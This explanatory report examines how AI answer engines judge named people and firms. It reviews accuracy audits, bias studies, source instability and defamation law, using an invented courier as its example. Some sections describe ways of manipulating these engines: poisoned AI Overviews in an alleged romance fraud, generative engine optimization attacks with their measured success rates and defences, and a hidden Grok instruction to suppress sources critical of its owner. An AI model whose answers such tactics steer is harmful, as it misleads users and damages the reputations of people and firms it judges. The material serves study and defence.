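# Accountability when answer engines judge people and companies

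## What does an answer engine do when it judges someone?

An answer engine replies to a question with text it composes itself, usually from web pages it has just retrieved, and adds links to some of those pages. Examples include ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok (the chatbot on the social network X) and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google has placed above many search results since 2024. Search engines used to rank pages that other people had written and leave users to read them. Friedmann (2026), in *Great Disappearance Acts*, calls the older systems extractive, because they return a list of relevant links, and the newer ones abstractive, because they return a synthesis.

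When someone asks an answer engine about a person or a company, the answer often includes a judgment, such as that a firm is dubious, a journalist is biased, or a supplier is risky. This report calls such an answer, or the part containing the judgment, an evaluative output. The subject is the person or company the output is about, and the provider is the company that offers the engine to the public.

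An answer engine's judgment is harder to check than a factual claim. If an answer puts a firm's head office in the wrong city, anyone can look up the address, but no record shows whether a firm is "dubious". An owner who wants to object to that word first has to work out what it means and where it came from, and tracing its origin requires some knowledge of how the engine produces its text.

### From question to answer

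Suppose four web pages mention Harrow Freight, an invented courier. A reporter at the fictional Eastmere Gazette writes that the regional consumer office logged 41 complaints about the firm last year, most of them about late parcels. A forum user complains about a lost parcel and a missing refund. The firm states on its own site that it carries 300,000 parcels a year, and a trade directory lists its address and licence number. A user then asks an answer engine, "Is Harrow Freight a scam?"

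The question already contains an accusation. If the user had asked how fast the firm delivers, honesty would not have come up. Wording also affects whether a written answer appears. In Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which covers a month of browsing by 900 US adults, 60% of Google searches that began with a question word produced an AI summary, compared with 18% of all searches. The share was 8% for searches of one or two words and 53% for searches of ten words or more. So a user who typed only the firm's name would probably have got only links, while one who spelled out a suspicion would have had a good chance of getting a written answer.

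Google withholds some Overviews. It says it shows them where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses", but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) points out that the company does not publish the criteria or thresholds. It seems to withhold few for questions about named people. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, asked Google what each current member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. They got an Overview 93.8% of the time, compared with 8.1% for trending topics.

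The engine then retrieves pages. As Friedmann describes it, software converts the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the stored pages whose vectors are closest. A page full of the word "scam" lies close to a question about scams, so the angry forum post is more likely to be retrieved than the trade directory. The user's suspicion therefore affects which evidence the answer is based on.

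Google describes the sources of its Overviews as "top web results", but they are mostly different pages from the ordinary results below. Grossman and colleagues found that, on average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either list appeared in both. The Overview's list is also less stable. When they ran the same queries twice at the same moment, the overlap between the two runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.66 for Overviews and 0.78 for ordinary search. Adding a question mark, or changing "what is" to "what's", changed the sources further, and when the sources changed, the text tended to change too.

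The system then filters what it has retrieved and formats the rest as context for the language model. This step can decide the verdict. If the filter keeps the Gazette's 41 complaints but drops the 300,000 parcels, the model can't work out a complaint rate. With both figures, the rate is roughly one complaint for every 7,300 parcels. Whether that is good or bad depends on how other couriers do, which is not on any of the four pages.

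The language model then writes the answer. Its input is the user's question, the filtered passages and an instruction, hidden from the user, in which the system's programmers tell it to give priority to the retrieved material. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so an answer that opens with "Yes" will very probably go on to explain why the answer is yes. Grossman and colleagues put 1,000 debate questions to Google, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming, and found that 33.4% of the resulting Overviews opened with an affirmative or a negative. For Google's chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure was 5.6%. These were questions about policy, so the figures do not measure how often an engine declares a courier guilty. But both systems come from Google and run on related models, so the difference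 shows that a blunt opening depends on how a provider builds its product.

While writing, the model can also draw on patterns from its training and make a judgment that none of the retrieved pages contains. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, explains that the same query can produce different answers because the model samples its words at random from a probability distribution and because retrieval may return different documents on each call. One user may read that Harrow Freight is a scam, and the next that it is a licensed courier with some unhappy customers.

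Last, the system attaches links, which can make the text look better documented than it is. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua took place, Grossman and colleagues asked who had won, and the Overview named Paul. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained the claim.

### Who reads the answers, and who checks them

Answer engines have a very large audience. Google says its Gemini app has one billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). In an interview, OpenAI's Adam Fry said that ChatGPT had grown from 1 to 1.2 billion users in two months and that its "search-like queries" now equal about a fifth of Google's, as Schwartz reported in November in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). This is OpenAI's own estimate, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says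 ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that the company has not explained how it made the comparison. The same article reports that, according to OpenAI, users increasingly want fresh information from ChatGPT on subjects including people, products and finance.

Overviews have spread too, though the samples differ too much to give a clean growth rate. Pew found them on 18% of searches in March 2025. Grossman and colleagues got them on 51.5% of 5,000 real users' queries in December 2025. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports them on about 42% of the searches its participants made in January and February 2026.

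Few of these readers click through to an answer's sources. In Pew's data, people clicked on a link inside the AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without. They also ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary, against 16% of pages without. Pew re-ran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some panelists may have seen something different in March, and it counted only the first three links. The Pew team returned to the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) and found that the differences in clicking and in ending the session persisted after controlling for the length and form of the query and for each panelist's habits. The team makes no causal claim, because people may bring different needs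 to the searches that trigger a summary.

Agarwal and Sen addressed that problem with an experiment. They recruited 1,065 US users, had them install a browser extension, and randomly assigned them to see Google as usual, Google without the Overviews, or Google's conversational AI Mode. On searches that triggered an Overview, users who saw it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by users for whom the extension had removed it. Overviews also increased searches that ended without any click by a third. In a later abstract, Agarwal (2026) revised these effects slightly upward, to 39.8% and 34.5%. Users without Overviews were just as satisfied with their searches. The participants were desktop Chrome users from a paid survey platform, so the exact size of the effect may not carry over to phones. Chapekis and colleagues note that an Overview on a phone may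 display no sources until the user taps "Show more".

Across Google as a whole, as many as 68% of US searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a website, according to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro reported in UCLA Anderson Review. Most people who read that Harrow Freight is unreliable will therefore never open the Gazette or see the 41 complaints, let alone the 300,000 parcels.

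### A ladder from link to recommendation

What an answer adds to its sources matters even more when nobody reads the sources. The table shows answers about Harrow Freight that add progressively more, from pure retrieval at the top to advice at the bottom.

| Rung | What the user reads | Whose claim it is |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Eastmere Gazette: Complaints about local courier | The reporter's |
| Snippet | "... the office logged 41 complaints about Harrow Freight last year, most of them about late parcels ..." | The reporter's, in an excerpt that software cut |
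| Quotation | One customer wrote: "They lost my parcel and kept my money." | The customer's |
| Attributed report | According to the Eastmere Gazette, the consumer office logged 41 complaints about Harrow Freight last year. | The reporter's, reworded |
| Summary | Customers report late deliveries, lost parcels and missing refunds. | Several people's, merged into a sentence none of them wrote |
| Inference | Harrow Freight probably loses more parcels than other couriers. | No source's |
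| Characterization | Harrow Freight is an unreliable company. | No source's |
| Score | Trustworthiness: 3 out of 10. | No source's |
| Recommendation | Avoid Harrow Freight and book another courier. | No source's |

On the first four rungs, every claim comes from an author on the web. The engine adds no claims of its own, but it can still mislead by selecting a complaint and omitting the sentence after it.

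This distinction starts to blur in the summary. In the sample sentence, one forum user's post about a missing refund became "customers" reporting refunds that never came. A careless summary can add a good deal that its sources lack, yet look the same on the screen as a careful one that adds nothing.

An inference, characterization, score or recommendation is a new claim unless a source already made it. The inference about other couriers needs a comparison that none of the four pages supplies. The characterization requires a decision about how many late parcels make a company unreliable. The score of 3 out of 10 needs a scale, but nobody has defined how it is measured or which firms it compares. The recommendation depends on assumptions about the user, who may have a cheap parcel to send and no other courier in town.

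The ladder ranks answers by what the engine adds, not by how harsh they are. If a Gazette editorial called Harrow Freight "a disgrace", then "the Gazette calls Harrow Freight a disgrace" is an attributed report. A bare "Yes" in reply to "Is Harrow Freight a scam?" is a severe characterization, even though the user supplied the word "scam". A characterization with a link is harder to place, because many readers will take it for an attributed report and, judging by the click figures, hardly any will open the link and learn otherwise.

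### Words with facts inside them

Most damaging words both evaluate their subject and imply that certain things are true. They fall between statements of fact, such as "Harrow Freight holds a haulage licence", which can be checked against the register, and statements of taste, such as "Harrow's green vans are ugly", which no discovery about the vans could prove wrong.

"Fraudulent" is almost entirely factual. It implies that somebody deceived customers on purpose and gained by it. "Risky" implies that some loss is more likely than usual and that the loss is more than a sensible person should accept. One could in principle check only the first of these claims. Calling a journalist "biased" implies that they depart from fair coverage consistently and in one direction. One can count articles to test the consistency and the direction, but people will still disagree about what fair coverage would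 have looked like. "Dubious" is the vaguest of these words, implying little more than that there are unspecified reasons for doubt.

The grounds of an evaluation are the factual claims it rests on, which German courts call connecting facts (*Anknüpfungstatsachen*). Identifying them separates two objections that the subject might raise. Harrow Freight could object that the grounds are false because the consumer office never logged 41 complaints. Or it could accept the number and object that the grounds are too weak for the word, because late parcels do not make a fraud. One can learn a human critic's grounds by asking "what makes you say so?", but an answer engine responds to that question by generating new text, which may list reasons that played no part in the first answer.

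### The legal terms

Defamation is the legal wrong of damaging someone's reputation by communicating a false statement about them. American lawyers usually list four elements: a false and defamatory statement about the claimant, publication to someone else, fault on the speaker's part, and either actual harm or a type of statement that requires no proof of harm. German law covers similar cases through several provisions of its civil and criminal codes and through a general right of personality. German courts distinguish sharply between factual claims and value judgments.

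In defamation law, a statement is published once one person other than its subject receives it. An answer about Harrow Freight can therefore count as published if a single customer reads it, but not if only the firm's owner sees it. Repeating another person's defamatory claim generally counts as publishing it again, so adding "according to a forum post" gives less protection than many people think.

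Fault is the degree of blame that a claimant must prove. It ranges from negligence, a lack of reasonable care, to what American courts call actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials in the United States have had to prove actual malice, and the Supreme Court later extended the rule to public figures. In Germany a claimant need not prove fault to have a statement stopped, but must prove it to get damages. Courts and lawmakers developed these standards without language models in mind, and a claimant has to look for the blame among the people who built and ran the system.

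Intermediary protection shields hosts and search engines from liability for what others wrote. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (2022) exempts a hosting service as long as it does not know of the illegal content and acts quickly once it does. Both rules depend on a third party having supplied the content. The Gazette's reporter clearly supplied the linked article, but it is hard to name anyone who supplied "Trustworthiness: 3 out of 10". If no third party did, the sentence looks like the provider's own statement. A court in Munich has already had to rule on that question.

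## How reliable and independent are its judgments?

Accountability for evaluations matters more if they often go wrong, and an answer that calls Harrow Freight unreliable can go wrong in three ways. The grounds may be false, for example if the answer cites 41 complaints when the consumer office logged 4. The verdict may be unstable, so that the next customer who asks is told the firm is fine. Or an interested party, such as a rival courier, may have steered the answer. Researchers have measured false grounds fairly well, but they have studied instability mostly in the choice of sources and steering mostly in the laboratory.

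### Wrong grounds

The widely repeated finding that one AI Overview in ten is mistaken comes from a test that the New York Times commissioned from Oumi, an AI startup. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. Oumi entered the questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 hard factual questions with one known answer each, into Google. If no Overview appeared, the software waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. It then collected the text of the Overview and the passages it linked to. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether the answer matched the known one, and a model of its own to judge whether the linked passages supported each claim.

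In the 2026 round, when Google's Gemini 3 was writing the Overviews, 91% of the 1,609 that could be scored gave the right answer. Only 39% were both right and fully supported by the linked passages. The passages supported 67% of the 4,876 individual claims. An Overview counts as right if it answers the question correctly, even if it adds a false detail.

Oumi also compared two generations of Google's model on 158 questions. Correct answers rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3, but answers that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56% of all answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers rather than of all answers.

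Google said the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder. A spokesperson objected that SimpleQA's questions don't resemble what people search for and that some of its reference answers are wrong. Google prefers its own smaller, fact-checked version. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other. That addresses the objection about wrong reference answers, but not the one about obscure trivia being unlike ordinary searches.

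In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, researchers sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got Overviews on 13.7% of them. A language model split these Overviews into 98,020 individual factual claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. For 7.0%, no cited page addressed the claim. One Overview, for example, stated that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival, but none of its sources mentioned AXS. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with each other on 1.4%. Two people re-checked 100 of the model's decisions and agreed with 98.

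The unsupported share was 33% in Oumi's audit and 11% in the other, probably in part because the audits checked claims against different text. Oumi used only the passages that Google's links highlight, while the other team used whole pages. If the Gazette gives the number of complaints in its second paragraph but the link highlights the fifth, a claim stating that number fails Oumi's test and passes the other. The 11% may be a little high, because that team could not read social media posts, and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the five sites that the Overviews cited most.

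Neither figure for support measures whether a claim is true. An Overview can state something true that isn't in its sources, or faithfully repeat a false forum post. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the first page of ordinary results. But the team found that the quality of an Overview's sources had little to do with how faithfully it reported them.

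### How many wrong answers a second?

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) applied the one-in-ten error rate to more than 5 trillion Google searches a year. They estimated 500 billion erroneous summaries a year, or about 16,000 every second. The calculation assumes that every search shows an Overview. The table repeats it using the shares of searches with an Overview that different studies have found.

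| Share of searches with an Overview | Origin of the share | Wrong Overviews per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Schneier and Sanders, implicitly | 15,900 |
| 51.5% | Grossman and colleagues, real users' queries, December 2025 | 8,200 |
| 42% | Agarwal and Sen, US participants, early 2026 | 6,700 |
| 18% | Pew, US adults, March 2025 | 2,900 |
| 13.7% | *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, trending queries, spring 2026 | 2,200 |

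*Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) reports up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 7,100 a second. This figure is based on a 9% error rate and assumes that half of all searches show an Overview.

The number therefore falls by half or more once the missing Overviews are taken out, and even the lower rows are rough. The 10% comes from deliberately hard questions, which the software repeated until Google produced an Overview. Google may be right to withhold an Overview on the first attempt, in which case the retries count errors that most users would never have seen. On the other hand, the test ignored false details outside the question. Thousands of errors a second is a reasonable order of magnitude, but these figures don't show how many of the errors concern a person or a company, or how many of those are judgments.

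### When journalists grade the answers

The largest study to look at judgments directly is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and "editorialization", meaning a value judgment that the cited source does not contain.

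Forty-five percent of the answers had a significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the other answer engines, mostly because it named broadcasters as sources without linking to anything they had published.

Two of the ratings come close to measuring evaluative outputs. The journalists found that 6% of answers significantly failed to separate opinion from fact. When asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", which was a politician's view from a Czech radio interview. The journalists also found significant editorialization in 141 (6%) of the 2,221 answers that drew on a participating broadcaster. For instance, Perplexity called the formula behind Donald Trump's tariffs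 politically motivated and cited two articles by the German broadcaster ZDF, but neither article contains that claim.

One of the 30 questions, "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", asked for a verdict on a named person. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 40% of the answers to it, compared with 14% for "Where is Elon Musk from?" The rate was even higher, at 47%, for a factual question about the changing death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar.

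In its answer to the Orbán question, Gemini also listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the Hungarian leader's critics, when SVT had only reported what critics said. An answer engine can thus misjudge a subject the user never asked about.

These percentages depend on who did the grading. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and for editorialization the range was 2% to 15%. Some of that variation must come from how strict the graders were. The journalists were also judging how answer engines had treated their own employers' work, and each question began with a request to use that employer's sources where possible, which may have led Gemini to claim sources it did not have.

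Only the BBC has repeated its test. Its first round, published in February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of answers, and its part of the larger study found them in 37%. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants have had several new models since the larger study, so its 45% figure describes the products of mid-2025.

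In the BBC's comparison, the assistants declined to answer 3% of the questions in the first round and 17 of 3,113, or 0.5%, in the larger study. This trend is bad for people whom an engine judges without good evidence.

### Verdicts that change between runs

An answer engine's verdict can change without anyone having corrected it. In simultaneous repeat runs, Grossman and colleagues found Overviews less stable than ordinary search. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less stable still, with a source overlap of 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from a phone to a desktop computer lowered the overlap for Overviews from 0.66 to 0.55. The overlap between an Overview and Gemini's answer to the same question averaged only 0.11, although Google makes both.

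Across the queries that the team had reworded slightly, the correlation between the similarity of the sources and the similarity of the Overview's wording was 0.62. Shared words are a crude measure, though, because two answers can share most of their words even when one says "reliable" and the other says "unreliable".

Sielinski tested which websites three engines (Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini) cite on the more commercial topics of bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins. He submitted the same 200 queries per topic once a day for nine days, and also at ten-minute intervals. The cited pages hardly changed, so the variation in citations came from the engines. In one sample of SearchGPT's answers about running gear, Tom's Guide received 9.5% of the citations (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%). These intervals overlap, so even 200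 queries were too few to say which site SearchGPT cites more. Sielinski works for a vendor in this market, which gives him a commercial reason to recommend more measurement, but his point follows from ordinary sampling theory.

The owner of Harrow Freight can use the same theory to work out how many times to check. Suppose that an engine calls the firm a scam with probability *p* each time someone asks, and that the runs are independent. The chance that none of *n* runs uses the word is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the word turns up in one answer out of ten, a single check has a 90% chance of finding nothing, and the owner needs 29 checks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it turns up in one out of a hundred, he needs 299. Of every 1,000 customers who ask, about 100 read the accusation in the first case and 10 in the second. He may need even more checks, because Sielinski found signs that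 SearchGPT's citations drift within a single batch of queries, so neighboring runs are not fully independent.

Wording and language add to the variation. In the EBU study, Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT in French whether Trump was starting a trade war, and ChatGPT answered that he was, mainly against Canada and Mexico. When the Flemish broadcaster VRT asked the question in Dutch, Perplexity named the European Union as the main target. The two answers were confident and incompatible, but the engine, the language and the requested sources all differed, so the example can't show which of them mattered.

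### Slant toward named people and firms

An engine can also give the same verdict every time and still favor one side. Repeating a question doesn't reveal this bias, so researchers compare how models treat many subjects.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared how a range of models judge several thousand political figures from recent history. They asked each model to describe each person, and in a separate step had the description graded from very negative to very positive. Because the first prompt did not ask for an opinion, the grades capture the judgment that comes with an ordinary description. People who had opposed the Chinese government, such as the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, received more positive grades when the researchers asked in English than when they asked the same model in Chinese. Western and non-Western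 models also disagreed about the main actors in geopolitical conflicts, and Western models disagreed with one another about inclusion and inequality. The study doesn't show which model is right, since there is no correct grade for a politician. The researchers also tested the models without live web pages, and retrieval could weaken or strengthen the pattern.

News outlets are one case where an answer engine's judgments can be compared with human ones, because media researchers and fact-checkers rate them too. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate the credibility of news sites. The models' rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean identical rankings), but their correlation with human experts was only 0.50. All nine leaned liberal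 in their ratings of American outlets, and when the researchers assigned a model a partisan role, its ratings shifted sharply toward that side. The larger models more often declined to rate an outlet they had too little information about, and the smaller ones made more mistakes.

The gap between 0.79 and 0.50 matters to anyone who checks a verdict by asking a second engine. Models trained on much of the same text can share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who investigated separately.

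There is less evidence about companies. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman et al., 2024) found that models tended to link global brands with positive attributes and local ones with negative attributes. That pattern would disadvantage a regional courier like Harrow Freight, but the experiment tested associations between brands and adjectives, whereas a user who asks an answer engine about a firm usually gets a paragraph built on retrieved pages. Providers' own tests for political even-handedness mostly cover political topics, so they are weak evidence of how a model treats a haulage company.

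Slant can also enter through retrieval. When Grossman and colleagues asked what members of Congress and their defeated rivals were known for, a media-rating site classed 11.4% of the Overviews' sources as questionable, compared with 15.0% of Gemini's and 10.6% of ordinary search's. The difference between Overviews and ordinary search is small, and the site had rated only about half the sources. Gemini's reliance on Fandom, a network of fan-written wikis, and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI generates with its model Grok, looks more worrying. Gemini's answers about a person may therefore rest on text that another provider's model wrote.

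### Pages written to be quoted

Some people try to change what an engine says. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used poisoned AI Overviews to convince women that he played in the NFL, and that he and a partner took $1.3 million from dozens of them. The charge is unproven, but if it is true, the search engine misled women who used it to check his story.

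Businesses also sell milder ways to influence answer engines. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means rewriting web pages so that answer engines are more likely to select and cite them. It targets the step between retrieval and writing, where a program called a reranker picks the few pages that the language model will use. Adding statistics, citations and an authoritative tone improves a page's chances of being picked.

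Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, studied pages rewritten this way with bad intent. The rewritten pages keep the facts of the originals, so they pass fact-checking. A filter that penalizes statistics and citations would also penalize honest authors, because good pages contain them too. For example, a rival of Harrow Freight could publish a comparison of local couriers with a table, a methodology section and a link to the Gazette, and report Harrow's 41 complaints but leave out the 300,000 parcels. Every sentence would be true, and the page would have the features that rerankers favor.

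In tests on the team's own system, attacks using seven generative engine optimization (GEO) methods succeeded 50.32% of the time on average. The team then trained a reranker to prefer original pages to their rewritten versions and gave the language model written guidance about which sources to rely on. The success rate fell to 6.20%, and the system kept 94.12% of its use of harmless evidence. These results show that the weakness exists and that a provider could do much to reduce it, but they don't measure how many live answers people have already manipulated.

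GEO may not work as well as its sellers promise. Grossman and colleagues point out that a page optimized for one engine may not appear in another, and that an Overview's sources vary from run to run. But manipulation is easier when the target is narrow. Many sites compete to be cited on running gear, while a search for a small courier or a private individual may find only four pages, so one self-published post can be a quarter of the evidence. Shopifreaks' *Google's AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (2026) mentions a BBC podcast host who steered an Overview with such a post on a blog.

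Writing a web post takes little effort now. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real users' questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran the cited pages through Pangram, a tool that detects machine-written text, which classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. Those pages are not necessarily wrong, and any detector makes mistakes. The study left out questions about companies, where the commercial motive to publish such pages is stronger, but it mentions brands that publish AI-written "best X" lists and rank themselves first.

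### Sources with a stake

The citation checks described so far test whether a page supports a sentence. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, also consider whether the page's author has a stake in what the page says. An answer may recommend a product based on a review, cite the review correctly and pass every such check, even though the reviewer earns a commission on each sale.

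Zhou and colleagues turn this into a test with four yes-or-no judgments about a query, a source and the answer:

- *I*: the source has a relationship to the subject of the query that matters to the question.
- *A*: the answer adopts the source's claim.
- *M*: the relationship affects how a reader should interpret the claim.
- *D*: the answer adequately discloses the relationship.

The answer has omitted something material exactly when *I*, *A* and *M* are yes and *D* is no. If the record leaves any of the four unknown, the result is "unresolved", even when a "no" on *I*, *A* or *M* would already rule out an omission. Zhou and colleagues want a finished audit to document all four, so missing evidence of a relationship never counts as proof of independence.

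The Harrow Freight example shows why this is useful. The figure of 300,000 parcels a year comes from the firm's own website and makes the 41 complaints look few. Suppose an answer says, with a link, "Harrow Freight carries 300,000 parcels a year and receives few complaints." The link supports the number. But the source is the firm being judged, the answer adopts its figure, the favorable judgment depends on that figure, and the answer doesn't tell the reader that the figure is the firm's own. The result is 1. If the answer had said "the company says it carries 300,000 parcels", *D* would be yes and the result would be 0. The number may be accurate in both versions, and Zhou and colleagues note that ownership alone does not make a source unusable.

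The work provides a specification and a checking program. The program handled all 81 combinations of yes, no and unknown correctly (1 omission, 15 clean results and 65 unresolved), but the records were synthetic and the judgments were supplied to it. No one has yet tested whether two people would agree on *M* for real pages, and the work doesn't estimate how often live answers hide a stake. An honest audit of real answers might also return "unresolved" most of the time, as the program did for these combinations, because affiliate deals and sponsorships are often hard to establish from outside.

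Providers have commercial interests that could bias their judgments. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews cite Google's own sites, including YouTube, significantly more often than ordinary Google search does. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that ads still appear on pages with an Overview, sometimes above it. An Overview may therefore judge a firm that advertises with Google, or a competitor of one. None of these audits tested whether buying ads changes the verdict. Outsiders would struggle to test this because they would need otherwise identical firms with and without an advertising budget.

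A provider can also steer verdicts through its hidden instructions to the model. In one clear case, in February 2025, users of Grok found a line in its instructions telling it to ignore sources that said Donald Trump or Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, wrote that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. Checking Grok's citations would not have revealed the instruction, because it worked by leaving sources out. Users found it only because Grok printed its instructions when asked.

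### The missing error rate

Nobody appears to have measured how often answer engines' judgments about people and companies are wrong. Oumi used questions that have a single known answer, and "Is this firm dubious?" does not have one. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* broke text into factual claims, so it could check the 41 complaints but not whether they justify the word "unreliable". The EBU's 6% figure for editorialization covers only judgments that were missing from the cited source and that a reader might attribute to a broadcaster. Yang and Menczer compared verdicts with those of experts, but only for news outlets.

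The share of correct verdicts can't be derived from the share of claims that the cited pages support. If the pages support 89% of claims, and a verdict rests on three claims that fail independently, then all three are supported in about 70% of cases (0.89³). The independence assumption is probably false, since errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Even without that problem, the figure would not measure correctness, because a verdict with one unsupported claim can still be right, and the rival's comparison page would lead to a wrong verdict even if it supported every claim.

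To measure reliability directly, researchers would need to ask an engine real questions about named people and companies, run each question several times, and have experts in the trade with no stake in it judge from the full evidence whether the engine's descriptions fit. The study would also have to report how often the experts disagreed, because an engine can't be expected to match experts more closely than they match one another. When an engine calls a subject "risky", researchers could also wait a year and count the losses.

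## Can an evaluation be defamatory, or is it protected opinion?

A court hearing a complaint about the word "unreliable" first asks whether the word states a fact or expresses an opinion, and the answer decides most disputes over evaluative outputs. If "Harrow Freight is a scam" states a fact, the provider can be liable if the statement is false. If it is an opinion, the firm may have to tolerate it even if few people agree. American, English and German courts all make this distinction, but they draw the line in different places and set different conditions for protecting an opinion.

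### The United States: provable falsity

The leading American case began with a brawl at a high school wrestling meet in Ohio in 1974. The state's athletic association put the Maple Heights team on probation, but a court overturned that decision after the coach, Michael Milkovich, testified. The next day a local sports columnist wrote that anyone who had attended the meet "knows in his heart" that Milkovich had lied under oath. Milkovich sued for libel, and the litigation lasted nearly 15 years. Ohio's highest court first ruled that the column stated facts. In a school superintendent's separate suit, it later ruled that the same column was opinion, partly because readers expect invective on a sports page.

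In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co* (1990), the US Supreme Court sided with a coach accused of perjury and refused to create a separate constitutional privilege for opinion. Someone who says "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that he knows facts showing that Jones lied, and adding "in my opinion" does not reduce the damage. Opinions are still protected by the rule that a statement on a matter of public concern must be provable as false before anyone is liable for it. The perjury accusation met that test because a jury could compare what Milkovich told the association with what he told the court. An accusation that a mayor shows abysmal ignorance by following Marx and Lenin would not meet it. The Court also continued to protect exaggeration that no reader takes literally, such as calling a developer's hard bargaining "blackmail".

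The rule covers media defendants, and the Court left open whether it covers anyone else. Answer engine providers have said for years that they are not media, but they could end up arguing that they are for the purposes of this rule.

Justice Brennan dissented, although he agreed with nearly all of the Court's reasoning, and his dissent explains why undisclosed facts matter. Suppose a speaker says that he has never met Jones before, that Jones claims to be 25 but looks 16, and that he thinks Jones lied about his age. The listener has all the evidence and can see that the speaker is guessing. Saying only "Jones is a liar" suggests that the speaker knows something the listener doesn't. Brennan borrowed a similar example from the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often consult. "I think he must be an alcoholic" may be libelous on its own, but not if the writer first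 explains that he twice saw the man in a deck chair at half past five with a drink in his hand.

The majority gave less protection to speakers who state their facts, because they can still imply a falsehood if those facts are wrong or incomplete. An answer that calls Harrow Freight unreliable because of 41 complaints, but omits the 300,000 parcels, is open to a claim on that ground. Harrow Freight would still have to identify the false fact that the omission implies, for example that it loses an unusual share of its parcels.

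### Rankings and credit ratings

American courts have applied these ideas to companies that sell or publish evaluations, and the evaluators have mostly won.

In 2002 Google cut the PageRank of Search King, an Oklahoma company that sold advertising on other people's high-ranking sites. PageRank was the score Google gave a page to indicate its importance. Search King sued for interference with its contracts. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal trial court assumed that Google had lowered the score on purpose and dismissed the case anyway. The court held that the score was a protected opinion, even though software had calculated it, because a rating of a site's relative significance could not be proved false.

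*Jefferson County School District v. Moody's* (1999) was about words rather than a number. A Colorado school district was selling bonds and had not hired the rating agency Moody's to rate them. On the day of the sale, Moody's published a comment that gave the district's debt a negative outlook and mentioned "ongoing financial pressures". Buyers backed out, and the district had to offer better terms. The federal appeals court found both phrases too vague to prove false, and the district could not identify a specific false factual claim behind them. But the court added that the same phrases might not have been protected if Moody's had coupled them with specific factual claims.

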